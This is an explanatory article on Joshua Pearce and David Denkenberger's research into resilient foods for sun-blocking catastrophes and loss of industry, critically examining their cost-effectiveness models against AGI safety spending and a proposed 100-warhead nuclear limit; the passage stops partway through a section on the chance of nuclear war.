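# Joshua Pearce on resilient foods and AGI safety as catastrophe spending

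## Food without sunlight: the book, the first papers and ALLFED, 2014 to 2018

Resilient foods are foods that people could still produce with little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms grown on wood, bacteria fed on natural gas, or seaweed. The engineers David Denkenberger and Joshua M. Pearce began to study them in the early 2010s, at first calling them "alternative" or "alternate" foods. They wanted a way to keep people alive if a nuclear war, supervolcanic eruption or asteroid impact put enough smoke or dust into the air to block the sun and make most farming fail for years.

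The work belongs to the study of existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of what it could have achieved. A famine would probably leave survivors, but a civilization that collapsed might never recover. Because of that possibility, Denkenberger, Pearce and two co-authors compared a dollar spent on food preparations with a dollar spent on AGI safety in 2021 and 2022. AGI safety is research meant to keep artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all human tasks at least as well as people) from causing a catastrophe.

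Pearce is a materials engineer best known for open-source hardware, meaning laboratory instruments and other tools whose makers publish the designs so that anyone can build and change them. For most of the period covered here he worked in materials science and electrical engineering at Michigan Technological University, and he later moved to Western University in Ontario. The idea for the food work came from Denkenberger. According to ALLFED, the nonprofit that grew out of that work, in 2011 he read a paper called *Fungi and Sustainability*, which predicted that fungi would restore the planet after a disaster and perhaps make it habitable for some later intelligent species. He wondered whether people could instead survive by eating the mushrooms.

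### Why the problem is food

Soot or sulfate that reaches the stratosphere can stay there for years, reducing sunlight, temperatures and rainfall below. *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025), a review that Pearce and Denkenberger co-wrote, reports that in the most severe models of nuclear winter, the cold and dark that would follow the burning of many cities, about 90% of the world's staple crops are destroyed in the worst year. *Resilience to global food supply catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2015), which Pearce also co-wrote, put the worst effects in the first few years but expected significant cooling to last one or two decades. Denkenberger and Pearce planned for five years, though ten is possible.

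Baum and colleagues estimated that the world's food stocks would feed everyone for only four to seven months, and the 2025 review puts the figure at about six. Six months of food for everyone would feed a tenth of the population for five years. That is also the share that Denkenberger, Pearce and colleagues (2019), in *Food Without Sun*, expected to survive five years on stored food in an extreme case. They estimated that as much as 97% of the population would survive if resilient foods were on the market to bring down prices.

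Most earlier writers on the subject proposed storing more food. In an interview for Michigan Tech's *Bacterial Slime*, Pearce objected to the space this would take, since a household would need at least five years of supplies: "think bedroom size, not just a closet." Baum and colleagues add that stockpiles are expensive and that building them makes food scarcer for people who are hungry now. Aid from abroad, the usual remedy for a local famine, fails when every country is short of food at once.

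### The book and its foods

In *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), Denkenberger and Pearce described more than ten ways to make food from what would still be available after a catastrophe, chiefly dead vegetation and fossil fuels. Denkenberger and Pearce (2015) condensed the case in a journal article, *Feeding Everyone*. They compared the calories that all humans need over five years with the calories each method could supply, and estimated how fast each method could scale up. They concluded that humanity could feed itself for those five years if most infrastructure survived and trade and cooperation continued. They describe the analysis as order-of-magnitude, so any single figure could be several times too high or too low.

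Bacteria that live on methane, the main component of natural gas, can produce food without sunlight because they take both their carbon and their energy from the gas. An operator feeds gas into a bioreactor (a closed tank with controls), harvests the cells and pasteurizes them. The product is mostly protein and a poor source of carbohydrate. Companies already sell it as animal feed. In a 2013 interview with Nick Beckstead, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Denkenberger said he thought a graduate student could do a simple demonstration in a year by refitting an existing bioreactor, and that the food might cost on the order of $1 per person per day. García Martínez and colleagues now estimate that a full day's calories from this source would cost $1.65 to $2.81, and a day's protein $0.15 to $0.25. They calculate that the world's entire natural gas output would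 yield nearly three times the calories that humanity needs.

Sugar from wood starts from an existing industry too. Makers of cellulosic biofuel break down cellulose, the fiber in wood, straw and grass, into sugar and ferment it into ethanol. In an emergency they could skip the fermentation and sell the sugar as food. The process creates some toxins, which Denkenberger told Beckstead were probably too dilute to hurt anyone, though he wanted tests on animals or humans. Later plans add paper mills, which could be converted to make sugar. The world's annual wood harvest and crop residues would together cover roughly all human calorie needs, at $0.43 to $0.91 per person per day by García Martínez and colleagues' estimate. The sugar is the cheapest industrial food for bulk calories, and it supplies the carbohydrate that the bacteria lack.

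The mushrooms that gave Denkenberger the idea would provide food in two stages. First, fungi grow on logs or woody waste and people eat the mushrooms. Then cattle, sheep and other animals could eat the partly decomposed wood left behind, which is easier to digest. The book extended the second stage to beetles, rats and chickens. The 2025 review counts animals as a resilient food for a sun-blocking catastrophe only if they can digest woody fiber, which rules out chickens.

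Fish look less promising than they did in 2013, when Denkenberger believed that fertilizing the ocean with nitrogen and phosphorus could produce enough food for everyone in the world within a year and a half. The nutrients would grow algae, which would feed small, fast-breeding fish such as anchovies. Fishing today supplies about 1.7% of human calories, and García Martínez and colleagues cite ocean models in which a severe nuclear winter reduces the catch by up to 29%. They now treat ocean fertilization as an open research question. The outlook for seaweed has improved. Growers hang it on ropes in sheltered coastal water, then harvest and dry it, and the review reports that production could reach the equivalent of 45% of the world's calorie demand in less than a year.

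### Doubts about scale, speed and cooperation

The calorie totals measure raw material, but nobody would turn all the world's gas into bacteria while people needed it for heat, electricity and fertilizer. The number of tanks, converted mills and trained operators limits early output more than the supply of raw material does.

Speed is the harder constraint. García Martínez and colleagues define a resilient food partly by whether producers can expand it before stored food runs out, in about six months. But they say gas-fed bacteria would take a few years to meet the world's protein requirement, so other foods would have to fill the gap for the first year or two. Seaweed could fill part of it, but growing more seaweed requires making more rope, and the iodine in untreated seaweed limits how much people can eat. Cost is not a concern only for smaller amounts, about 10% of human food needs at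 $0.50 per dry kilogram or less.

The larger contribution comes from making better use of ordinary food. Animals eat 36% of the calories in the world's crops, and biofuels and other uses take a further 9%. In a severe nuclear winter, according to estimates in the 2025 review, giving those crops to people, rationing, managing stocks well and wasting less would together raise the food supply from 15% to 51% of what humanity needs. About half of the food needed could therefore be supplied without new technology. This makes the plan more believable than it was in 2014, and makes the bacteria and the wood sugar a smaller part of it, at least early on.

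Nobody has yet shown that production of the industrial foods can expand nearly as fast as needed, and the scale-up times will remain engineering estimates until someone runs pilots. García Martínez and colleagues recommend a pilot gas-protein plant, built by crews working around the clock, and trial conversions of paper factories. ALLFED lists pilots among its aims for the coming years.

Feeding people would also depend on countries cooperating. When world food production fell short by less than 1% in 2007 and 2008, many countries banned exports, including India, Vietnam, Egypt and China. A sun-blocking catastrophe would be many times worse. Baum and colleagues point out that only about 500 million of the world's 1.4 billion households are family farms, so most people would be in serious trouble if trade stopped. They add that each region would have to feed itself if transport failed. They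 also warn against putting everything into food resilience, since some of the money would come from efforts to prevent the catastrophe.

### What preparation would cost

In 2016 Denkenberger and Pearce estimated the cost of saving a life by preparing for a milder and more likely event, the 10% shortfall. This is a sudden loss of about a tenth of world food production, which the later papers widen to between 3% and 30%. A large volcanic eruption, a regional nuclear war or simultaneous bad harvests in several major farming regions could cause one. Denkenberger and Pearce put the chance at about 1% per year and the average death toll at about 500 million, mostly among people too poor to pay the higher food prices.

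Hardly any of the inputs are known precisely, so Denkenberger and Pearce used a Monte Carlo model. They gave each uncertain quantity a range and a probability distribution instead of a single number. The computer drew a random value for each quantity, calculated the answer, and repeated this 32,000 times. Denkenberger and Pearce report the interval that contains the middle 95% of the answers.

The money would pay for four things, each added to the one before. The first is a plan for how governments and industry should respond. The second is research, perhaps 30 to 300 laboratory studies, each testing something like one organism on one raw material. The third is developing the most promising foods outside the laboratory, and the fourth is training up to about 3% of the world's population in what to do.

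| Preparation in place | Assumed chance of feeding everyone | Assumed cost of this step | Cost per expected life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the present | 0.1–1% | – | – |
| Plan | 1–10% | $1–30 million | $0.30–300 |
| Plus research | 3–30% | $10–100 million | $0.30–400 |
| Plus development | 7–70% | $10–100 million | $0.20–400 |
| Plus training | 9–90% | $10–100 billion | $200–700,000 |

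An expected life is a life weighted by probability, so a 1% chance of saving 100 people counts as saving one expected life. An example with round numbers shows why the cost per expected life is low. A 1% yearly chance of 500 million deaths is 5 million expected deaths per year. A plan that raises the chance of feeding everyone by three percentage points prevents 150,000 of those deaths per year, or 1.5 million if it stays useful for ten years. If the plan costs $5 million, that is a little over $3 per expected life. Denkenberger and Pearce compared their upper bound of $400 with the roughly $3,000 that the best global health charities needed at the time to save a life.

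The health charities in that comparison can count bed nets and malaria deaths, but the chances in the second column of the table are the two authors' judgment, and they acknowledge that the results are only as reliable as the ranges that went in. The model also assumes that each step adds at least one percentage point to the chance of success. This excludes plans that governments file and then ignore, which is probably what happens to most plans and would add almost nothing. Without that minimum, the upper bounds on cost per life would be higher, perhaps much higher. The low cost of the first three steps still leaves a good deal of room for error. A plan would have to be only a tenth as effective as in the worst reported case before its cost per life reached $3,000.

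The table's first row also seems to conflict with the book. Denkenberger and Pearce had argued that with global cooperation humanity could feed everyone even without preparation, but two years later they put the chance of this working at 1% or less. Both claims can be true, because the book is about what is physically possible, while the cost estimate is about what frightened governments and companies would manage in practice with foods that few of them had heard of.

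A second estimate covers only the United States and a much worse event. *Cost-effectiveness of interventions for alternate food in the United States* (Denkenberger and Pearce, 2017) starts from a 0.3% chance per year of full-scale nuclear war and a 20% chance that such a war would block enough sunlight to cause mass starvation in the US, which together give about 0.06% per year. On those figures, planning, research and development would cost at most $20,000 per American life saved. This is much more than the $400 for the world as a whole, because the event is rarer and the model counts only Americans. It is still cheap by the standard Denkenberger and Pearce use, the millions of dollars that the US typically pays to save the life of one of its citizens.

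### A limit on warheads

The same models can show how much an attacker would harm itself. Pearce conceived and designed an analysis of this kind, *A National Pragmatic Safety Limit for Nuclear Weapon Quantities* (Pearce and Denkenberger, 2018). They concluded that a country with more than 100 warheads would, if it used them, do unacceptable damage to its own society through the effects on climate alone.

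They assumed the best case for the attacker, in which all its weapons hit their targets, no fallout drifts back, and nobody retaliates. They first asked whether 100 warheads would still deter an enemy, and took China, then the most populous country, as the hardest case. An attack on its 100 largest cities would kill about 34 million people directly, or 2.5% of the population, which they judged enough to deter any rational government.

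Pearce and Denkenberger next considered the attacker's own food supply. They calculated that if trade and industry broke down and world harvests fell by 10%, about 80% of Israelis would die, as would 70% of the Chinese, 60% of the British and North Koreans, and half the people in India and Pakistan. France, Russia and the US have enough farmland per person to avoid this, so they ran a separate Monte Carlo model for the US. They assumed that soot grows with the square root of the number of warheads, because the first ones go to the densest cities, where there is most to burn. By this rule, 100 warheads produce 12% as much soot as 7,000, despite being only 1.4% as many. In the model, 5 million Americans starve after the US uses 7,000 warheads abroad, 140,000 after it uses 1,000, and none after it uses 100.

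On these numbers, the case against arsenals of thousands is strong, but the case for a limit of 100 is weaker. The US model covers only three arsenal sizes, and starvation begins somewhere between 100 and 1,000 warheads, so the deaths alone could equally support a limit of 200 or 300. Pearce and Denkenberger therefore also rely on economic harm. Grain prices triple, Americans spend more than $12 trillion extra on food over a decade, and about 5% of them have extreme difficulty getting their next meal. But that harm follows from the use of 100 warheads, so anyone who finds it unacceptable should want an even lower limit. For the other countries, most of the deaths come from the assumed loss of trade and industry, which kills half of the British in the calculation before the smoke has any effect on harvests.

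Pearce and Denkenberger anticipate several military objections. One is that leaders may act irrationally, to which Pearce and Denkenberger reply that no policy protects against a nuclear power willing to commit suicide. Another is that a country might aim at missile silos far from cities, which would produce less smoke, but they answer that such targeting also deters less. The most serious is that an enemy's first strike could destroy much of a small arsenal, so a country needs spares. They would put the 100 warheads on submarines or aircraft that could survive such a strike, but concede that the effect of missile defenses and first strikes on stability needs more study.

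The limit depends on the attacker's own people going hungry, but Pearce and Denkenberger say in the same paper that resilient foods could in theory prevent all starvation in the US. A well-prepared country would therefore have less to fear from using its weapons. A commenter under the online essay *Should we be spending no less on alternate foods* responded to the related worry that food backups weaken deterrence, arguing that the power to kill half of an enemy's population is enough to deter it even if it has backup food. That addresses the fear of retaliation, but a prepared country would still be less restrained by the risk of causing famine at home.

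The proposal is also less strict than others. Gizmodo reported that it would cut the world total from just under 15,000 warheads to 900 or fewer if all nine nuclear states complied. The climate scientists Alan Robock and Owen B. Toon had argued for a world total of 100.

### ALLFED

Ray Taylor, who had worked as a medic in disaster response in Madagascar, contacted Denkenberger after the book came out, and in 2017 the two founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED). ALLFED's own history names only them as founders and describes Pearce as co-author of the book that inspired the organization, though some accounts also call him a co-founder. Pearce has been a regular scientific collaborator from the start. Consistent with ALLFED's account, Denkenberger listed ALLFED as an affiliation on the 2018 arsenal paper and Pearce did not, and the 2025 review lists only Western University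 for Pearce.

ALLFED works to identify, test and prepare resilient foods, and to help governments and communities use them in a crisis. Its scenarios now include the loss of electricity and industry as well as sunlight. Denkenberger, Pearce and several co-authors addressed this problem in *Feeding Everyone if the Sun is Obscured* in the year ALLFED was founded.

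## Loss of industry against AGI safety: the 2021 paper

A solar storm or a cyberattack could stop modern farming even though the sun would keep shining. Fertilizer plants, water pumps and oil refineries need electricity, and tractors need fuel from the refineries. Loss of industry here means the failure of electricity, and so of nearly everything that runs on it, across a region or the whole world. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (2021) compared a dollar spent preparing for this with a dollar spent on AGI safety. Denkenberger wrote the paper with Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute, Ross Tieman of ALLFED, and Pearce.

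Pearce and his co-authors describe several ways industry could be lost. In 1859 a solar storm, the Carrington event, damaged telegraph lines, the only electrical network of the time. A storm of that size today could cut power at high latitudes, which might stop a tenth of the world's industry. A nuclear weapon detonated at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse that could disable the grid over part of a continent. Attackers could also use malware or guns. In 2013 a sniper attack on one California substation disabled 17 transformers, and repairs took about a month. In an extreme pandemic, too few people might come to work to keep power plants running. Several electromagnetic pulses at once, or a solar storm much stronger than the one in 1859, could stop industry everywhere.

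### Farming by hand

Cole, Denkenberger, Pearce and two co-authors had already worked out a food plan for this case in *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (2016). They assumed that harvests would fall to the pre-industrial level, about 1.3 dry tons per hectare per year, and concluded that this could still feed everyone. The margin is thin if farmers use only existing fields. At that yield, the world's roughly 1.5 billion hectares of cropland would produce about 2 billion dry tons a year, and 8 billion people need around 1.5 billion. The remaining 0.5 billion or so would have to cover waste, seed and feed for working animals.

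The plan therefore includes ways to grow more. People would burn wood from landfills and spread the ash, which supplies phosphorus and potassium but no useful amount of nitrogen. For nitrogen, farmers would plant many more peas, beans and peanuts, which take it from the air. They would favor crops with a lot of calories per hectare, such as potatoes and yams. They could clear forest without chainsaws by cutting a ring of bark from each tree, letting the tree die and dry out, and burning it. Horses and cattle would pull carts, converted cars and rail cars, and ships would go back to sails. At a 2018 workshop in London, Denkenberger said that all of this together could feed everyone several times over.

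The 2021 comparison leaves out the harder case from *Feeding Everyone if the Sun is Obscured*, in which both industry and much of the sunlight are lost.

Getting food to people is harder than growing it. Stocks last a few months, most people live far from enough farmland, and trucks would soon run out of fuel. One group at the London workshop doubted that anyone could supply the cities before many residents died. People would also need to know the plan within days of losing the internet, but Denkenberger and his co-authors guessed that only thousands of people had heard of it.

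### What $30 million would buy

The package costed in 2021 starts with shortwave radio, whose signals can cross oceans without cables or satellites. For about $5 million, Denkenberger and colleagues would set up 10 large two-way stations and 4,000 small receivers, all with backup power. Each receiver would be connected to a laptop and a printer so that people could print instructions. The equipment would stay unplugged from the grid to protect it from an electromagnetic pulse. By their mapping, 80% of the world's population lives within about 40 kilometers of a proposed site, a day's journey without motor vehicles. The first message would be that a plan exists and nobody needs to panic, followed by advice on water, shelter and food.

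The rest of the money would pay for writing those instructions, testing them on people with no training, and helping governments plan where to move people. The same preparations would also work for a regional loss of industry, since nobody knows which region it would hit. Protecting the grid would be better, but the authors estimate this would cost about $20 billion for the United States and $100 billion for the world, and that covers only solar storms and electromagnetic pulses.

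The package is cheap because it consists mostly of information. It would put no tools, seeds or animals in place, so its value depends on whether frightened people would receive and believe the instructions and manage to follow them. When the paper appeared, nobody had run the tests on untrained people.

### Two sets of inputs

Denkenberger and colleagues measure the benefit as a share of far-future potential, the total value that humanity could still achieve. As with famine, the main danger is a collapse without recovery. Rebuilding could fail because people have used up the easily reached fossil fuels, the climate may not stay as stable as it has been for the past 10,000 years, or survivors may lose essential knowledge. A long collapse would also leave humanity more vulnerable to a supervolcano or an asteroid.

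A fraction of a percent of the far future means little by itself, so the authors needed something to compare it with. They chose AGI safety because many researchers on existential risk consider AGI the greatest such risk, and because philanthropies in that field give more money to it than to any other. A comparison with asteroid defense would have shown less, since the same researchers rank that risk lower. To estimate the value of AGI safety work, the authors adapted a model from the Oxford Prioritisation Project and used the same adapted model in both versions of their calculation.

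Model 1 uses Denkenberger's estimates and a poll of conference participants for its inputs on loss of industry, while Model 2 uses Sandberg's estimates. Both are Monte Carlo models, and the table gives the means of the ranges.

| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year of a global loss of industry | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Far-future potential lost if it happens | 16% | 7% |
| Share of that loss averted by preparation | 40% | 3% |
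| Chance per year of a 10% loss of industry | 3% | 0.4% |
| Far-future potential lost if it happens | 13% | about 0.03% |
| Share of that loss averted by preparation | 12% | 5% |
| Years that the preparation stays useful | 25 | 20 |
| Cost | $30 million | $50 million |

The 0.03% is the mean implied by Sandberg's published range, 0.001% to 0.1%. The paper's text has 0.4% instead, which is outside that range and does not fit the results.

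Evidence for the yearly chances of these disasters is poor. Published estimates for a solar storm like the one in 1859 range from about 0.033% to more than 1% per year, and the authors knew of no estimates for a global cyberattack or a pandemic that halts industry. For the global catastrophe, though, Denkenberger and Sandberg disagree most about whether preparation would work, and the 40% in Model 1 is more than ten times Sandberg's figure.

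The 40% and the 16% above it both come from the poll, which was held at the 2018 San Francisco meeting of Effective Altruism Global, a conference for people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. After a presentation, the audience estimated how much far-future potential humanity would lose in a global loss of industry, first with current preparation and then if someone had spent about $30 million beforehand. People chose from four ranges, the highest being 10% to 100%, and the authors replaced each answer with a single number near the geometric middle of its range. On the first question, half the people chose the top range, which the authors entered as 30%. Those answers contribute 15 of the 16 percentage points in the mean, so the result depends heavily on the number used to represent that very wide range. The audience had also chosen to attend and had just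 heard a presentation about the problem.

Multiplying the means by hand shows that most of the benefit in Model 1 comes from preparing for a 10% loss of industry. That preparation saves 3% × 13% × 12%, or about 0.05% of far-future potential, for each year it is in place. Preparation for a global loss saves 0.3% × 16% × 40%, or about 0.02%. The sum is close to the reported 0.07%. In Model 2 the total is about 0.0002%, hundreds of times less.

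Most of the average benefit in Model 1 comes from the smaller catastrophe, which the poll did not cover. The 13% comes from a separate survey, in which researchers estimated the damage from a 10% shortfall in food. Denkenberger and colleagues borrowed it because the two events might overlap, but they also explain why the events might not. If rich countries lost industry, their people would have to give up most meat, and the grain no longer fed to animals could make up for the lost harvest. Losing a tenth of the world's industry also seems unlikely to do almost as much lasting damage as losing all of it. Sandberg's figure for the smaller event, which is more than 200 times lower than his figure for the global one, seems closer to the truth.

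### The next dollar and the last

The first dollars spent on a programme usually do more good than the last. To allow for this, Denkenberger and colleagues assumed logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of total spending adds the same benefit. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million then helps as much as raising it from $10 million to $20 million, and the value of one more dollar is inversely proportional to the money already spent.

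They estimated that less than $100,000 had gone directly into preparing for loss of industry, mostly as volunteers' time. Spending would have to double a little over eight times to go from $100,000 to $30 million. Under the assumption, the next dollar is worth about 50 times as much as the programme's average dollar, and the last dollar about a sixth as much. For the $50 million programme in Model 2, the next dollar is worth about 70 times the average.

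The results compare each of these with one more dollar for AGI safety after $3 billion of spending. The ratio is the mean value of a dollar spent on preparation divided by that of a dollar spent on AGI safety. The confidence is the share of random draws of the inputs in which the dollar spent on preparation was worth more.

| Dollar spent on preparation | Model 1: ratio | Model 1: confidence | Model 2: ratio | Model 2: confidence |
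|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 20 | 88% | 0.05 | 50% |
| Average | 100 | 95% | 0.2 | 76% |
| Next | 5,000 | 99+% | 20 | 99% |

The models' results agree only for the next dollar. With Sandberg's inputs, the mean value of the whole $50 million programme is a fifth of that of spending the same money on AGI safety. The paper's probabilities that the average dollar beats AGI research are 76% and 95%. ALLFED's summary of the paper instead gives 50% to 88%, which are the figures for the last dollar.

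The agreement on the next dollar depends on counting only $100,000 as already spent. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that others have done related work on organic farming and open designs for basic machinery, perhaps worth tens of millions of dollars. They count it only against the later dollars, because some very cheap steps remained undone, such as collecting instructions for making hand tools and giving them to governments and radio owners. That argument is fair for the first few hundred thousand dollars. But if $10 million of the earlier work counts as money already spent, the next dollar in Model 2 is worth only about three times the average one, and its value falls from 20 times that of AGI safety spending to about 0.6 times.

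Logarithmic returns also explain how the authors could favor preparation at the margin and still rank AGI safety higher. In the summary of *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, a draft posted online in 2019, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues state that AGI safety is more important overall and should receive more money in total. The sums they proposed for preparation are between 1% and 2% of the $3 billion they expected for AGI safety.

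### How preparation can be likely to win with a lower mean

In Model 2, the average dollar spent on preparation has a 76% chance of outperforming a dollar spent on AGI safety, yet its mean value is a fifth as high. Both can be true, as they would be for two lottery tickets where one always pays $1 and the other pays $100 one time in twenty and otherwise nothing. The first ticket pays more 95% of the time, but the second is worth $5 on average.

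The published ranges allow a rough check of Model 2 that the paper does not include. The middle 90% of results, in trillionths of far-future potential per dollar, runs from 0.1 to 8 for preparation and from 0.008 to 5 for AGI safety. If both distributions are lognormal (skewed, with a long tail of high values), as are most of the paper's inputs, each median is the square root of the product of the range's two ends. The medians are then 0.9 for preparation and 0.2 for AGI safety, a ratio of about 4.5 to 1. Under the same assumption, preparation comes out ahead in about 74% of draws, close to the published 76%.

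The means do not match as well. Under the same assumption, they are about 2.2 trillionths for preparation and 1.4 trillionths for AGI safety, which would still put preparation ahead by 1.6 to 1. For the ratio to be 0.2, the mean for AGI safety has to be about 11 trillionths, more than twice the top of its 90% range. The real distribution must therefore have a longer tail than a lognormal, with well over half of the mean coming from the highest 5% of draws.

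Denkenberger and colleagues consider the confidences more reliable than the ratios, because a few extreme draws can change a mean so much. This is true, and it applies to the high ratios in Model 1 as well. But a confidence doesn't measure how much is gained or lost, which a funder who wants to protect as much of the far future as possible needs to know. The case for preparing against rare disasters also depends on taking small chances of enormous losses seriously. It would be inconsistent to do that for solar storms and ignore the small chance that AGI safety work is extremely valuable.

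### Robustness and early objections

The authors tested the result for the next dollar by moving inputs, one after another, to the pessimistic end of their ranges until AGI safety had the higher mean. This took seven changes in Model 1 and four in Model 2. They concluded that the case for spending a significant amount now is "quite robust."

Seven pessimistic values would be very unlikely to occur together if the errors were independent, but they may not be, since someone who overrates one part of a plan will probably overrate others. Changing from Denkenberger's inputs to Sandberg's already cuts the average ratio from 100 to 0.2. The test also left every input on the AGI side unchanged and covered only the next dollar. It may contain a mistake too, because the published list of pessimistic values for Model 2 has a programme cost of $5 million, which is the low end of the range and therefore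 optimistic. Unless this is a misprint, the other three changes would have been enough.

Readers of the 2019 draft raised some of the same doubts. One called it crazy to write "it can be said with 99%-100% confidence" when the authors admitted that the model itself might be wrong. The authors agreed to present the number as a result of the model, and in the published abstract they warn that uncertainty about the model and the theory would probably lower it. Another expected the trauma of a catastrophe to make people more careful to prevent the next one. Tieman replied that survivors would be struggling for food, water and shelter in small groups, with little ability to coordinate globally, and that harsh conditions might favor repressive societies that prevent rebuilding.

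Another objection was that losing industry might even improve the far future. Another thousand years of ordinary history would hardly matter compared with what humanity could eventually achieve, and the loss of supercomputers would slow AI development more than safety research. Denkenberger accepted that losing industry could be beneficial in the long run. He suggested adjusting the model's input for moral hazard, the chance that having a backup plan makes a catastrophe more likely or worse. But he pointed out that humanity would face volcanoes and asteroids in the meantime, and that a society without industry could support few researchers, who would "just be doing math on paper."

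His reply is a good answer to the idea that safety research would continue during a collapse. It is weaker on the harm of delay, because a civilization that recovers after a thousand years could resume the research. The moral hazard input in Model 1 also runs only from −3% to 3%, which is far too narrow to represent a catastrophe that might do good. The objection is strongest if recovery is nearly certain, since the paper's case depends on the chance that civilization never recovers. Even so, the reader who raised it agreed that such preparations deserve at least 1% of the AI safety budget, or $30 million on the paper's figure of $3 billion.

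## Resilient foods against AGI safety: the 2022 paper

The comparison with AGI safety began with resilient foods, in a model that Denkenberger posted on an effective altruism forum in two versions, in 2017 and 2018. The 2017 version counted only one route to lasting harm, in which a nuclear war blocks the sun, farming fails, civilization collapses, and survivors never rebuild it. On that basis, compared with an additional dollar for AGI safety, the average dollar of a $100 million food programme was worth about three times as much and the last dollar about half as much.

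The second version, Denkenberger's *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes* (2018), added other ways a food catastrophe could cause lasting harm. A traumatized world might turn to global totalitarianism, or people might build worse values into AGI. Denkenberger also surveyed researchers and corrected the AGI safety part of the model, which had allowed negative probabilities of catastrophe. The correction doubled the estimated value of AGI safety, but the additions raised the value of resilient foods by much more, so the ratio of resilient foods to AGI safety for the average dollar rose from 3 to 15.

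It is reasonable to count more than one kind of lasting harm, but doing so replaced a chain of steps that readers could dispute one at a time with a single number. In the first version, a full-scale war had about a 20% chance of destroying agriculture. Later versions include only an estimate of how much far-future potential such a war would destroy, so the chance of nuclear winter is no longer a separate input. Denkenberger wrote in the comments that people tend to put that chance near 100% or near 0%. His own estimate was still 20%, or about 50% if the attackers aimed to kill as many people as possible.

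Denkenberger and Sandberg, again with Tieman and Pearce, developed the second version into a journal article, *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (2022). The S model uses Denkenberger's inputs and a survey of researchers, and the E model uses Sandberg's inputs. Both models use the same calculation for AGI safety.

### The value of one more safety researcher

The AGI calculation estimates how much one more career in safety research would help, then divides that by the career's cost. Its core comes from an online tool by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey, both then at the Future of Humanity Institute. The Oxford Prioritisation Project, a volunteer group that spent early 2017 deciding where to give £10,000, built a larger model around the tool. Denkenberger and his co-authors changed several of that model's inputs.

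The authors begin with the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe despite all the safety work others will do. One estimate multiplies the total existential risk over the next 100 years (16%) by the share that comes from AGI (26%), which gives 4.2%. A second, direct estimate of the AGI risk is 8%. The authors give the first estimate two thirds of the weight, because splitting the question in two makes people think harder. The weighted average is 5.4%.

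The authors then estimate the effect of one person. They expect about 500 safety researchers by the time anyone builds a dangerous system, and guess that doubling the total work would avert another 3% of the bad outcomes, an average of 0.006% for each of the 500 extra researchers. Under logarithmic returns, the first of them would avert about 1.4 times the average. Someone who joins now may also attract others, so the authors count each new person as 2.3 eventual researchers. Multiplying these figures gives a reduction of about 0.019% of the AGI risk per career.

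Multiplying 0.019% by 5.4% gives about 0.001% of far-future potential. At $6 million per career, that is roughly 2 trillionths of far-future potential per dollar. This is only a product of means, but it falls within the middle 90% of the published range, 0.02 to 10 trillionths.

The 2.3 favors AGI safety, because the model leaves out the extra researchers' salaries. The $6 million counts against it. According to a commenter on *Quant model for AI safety donations*, the Oxford group had used $1.8 million, and the change alone cuts the value of a dollar by 70%. But Denkenberger and colleagues also raised both estimates of the risk.

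The people who built this model trusted it less than its later use might suggest. In *How much does work in AI safety help the world*, Cotton-Barratt and Dewey call their tool "quite a crude method" and expect its answer to be correct to within a few orders of magnitude. In *Oxford Prioritisation Project Review*, Sittler and Jacob L describe the group's models as "extremely speculative" and say the team developed them in the last few weeks. The member who built the AI safety model commented on *Expected value estimates we cautiously took literally* that they would not rely on such a model when deciding whether to donate.

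The Oxford group also lowered very high estimates because they are more likely to be mistaken. This cut the estimated value of giving $10,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AGI safety, from about 2 billion years of healthy life to 181 years. Denkenberger and his co-authors made no such adjustment for either resilient foods or AGI safety. They used the model because they knew of no other credible public one.

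### The value of preparing food

The food programme consists of planning, research and development, the first three steps whose costs Denkenberger and Pearce estimated in 2016. The authors compared its cost with the cost of similar work. Pilot plants for new chemical processes usually cost $1 million to $20 million each, and an international agricultural research center spends $20 million to $50 million a year. The table gives the means of the main inputs.

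| Input | S model | E model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year of full-scale nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Far-future potential lost if it happens | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss averted by preparation | 30% | 20% |
| Chance per year of a 10% shortfall | 3% | 0.9% |
| Far-future potential lost if it happens | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of that loss averted by preparation | 30% | 30% |
| Years that the preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |
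| Cost | $80 million | $40 million |

In the E model, almost all of the benefit comes from nuclear war. Multiplying 0.5% a year by 75 years, a 7% loss and a 20% reduction gives about 0.5% of far-future potential. Dividing that by $40 million gives about 130 trillionths per dollar. This is also a rough product of means, and it falls within the published range of 30 to 800 trillionths. It is about 75 times the figure for AGI safety, though the published ratio is only 10.

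Much of the benefit in the S model comes from the smaller catastrophe. Each year the preparation is in place, it saves about 0.08% of far-future potential by reducing the harm from nuclear war and 0.12% by reducing the harm from 10% shortfalls. With Sandberg's inputs, the figures are 0.007% and less than 0.0001%. Denkenberger wrote in 2018 that his view was in between, because he expected lasting harm to grow faster than the immediate damage.

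Sandberg's yearly benefit is therefore less than a twentieth of the S model's. His programme makes up much of the difference because it costs half as much and stays useful for 75 years, roughly the time industry takes to replace its infrastructure. The 75 years fit poorly with another argument in the paper. Denkenberger and colleagues say they give AGI safety a longer horizon than food partly because AGI would make food plans useless, either by destroying humanity or by providing much better technology. If Sandberg's preparation stayed useful for only 20 years, his ratio for the average dollar would fall from 10 to less than 3.

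### The chance of nuclear war

The S model starts with a fault tree that Barrett, Baum and Hostetler published in 2013. A fault tree sets out the failures that would have to occur together to cause an accident, with a probability for each. This tree covers only inadvertent war between the US and Russia, in which one side attacks because it wrongly believes it is under attack. Its estimates of the annual probability of such a war range from 0.02% to 7%.

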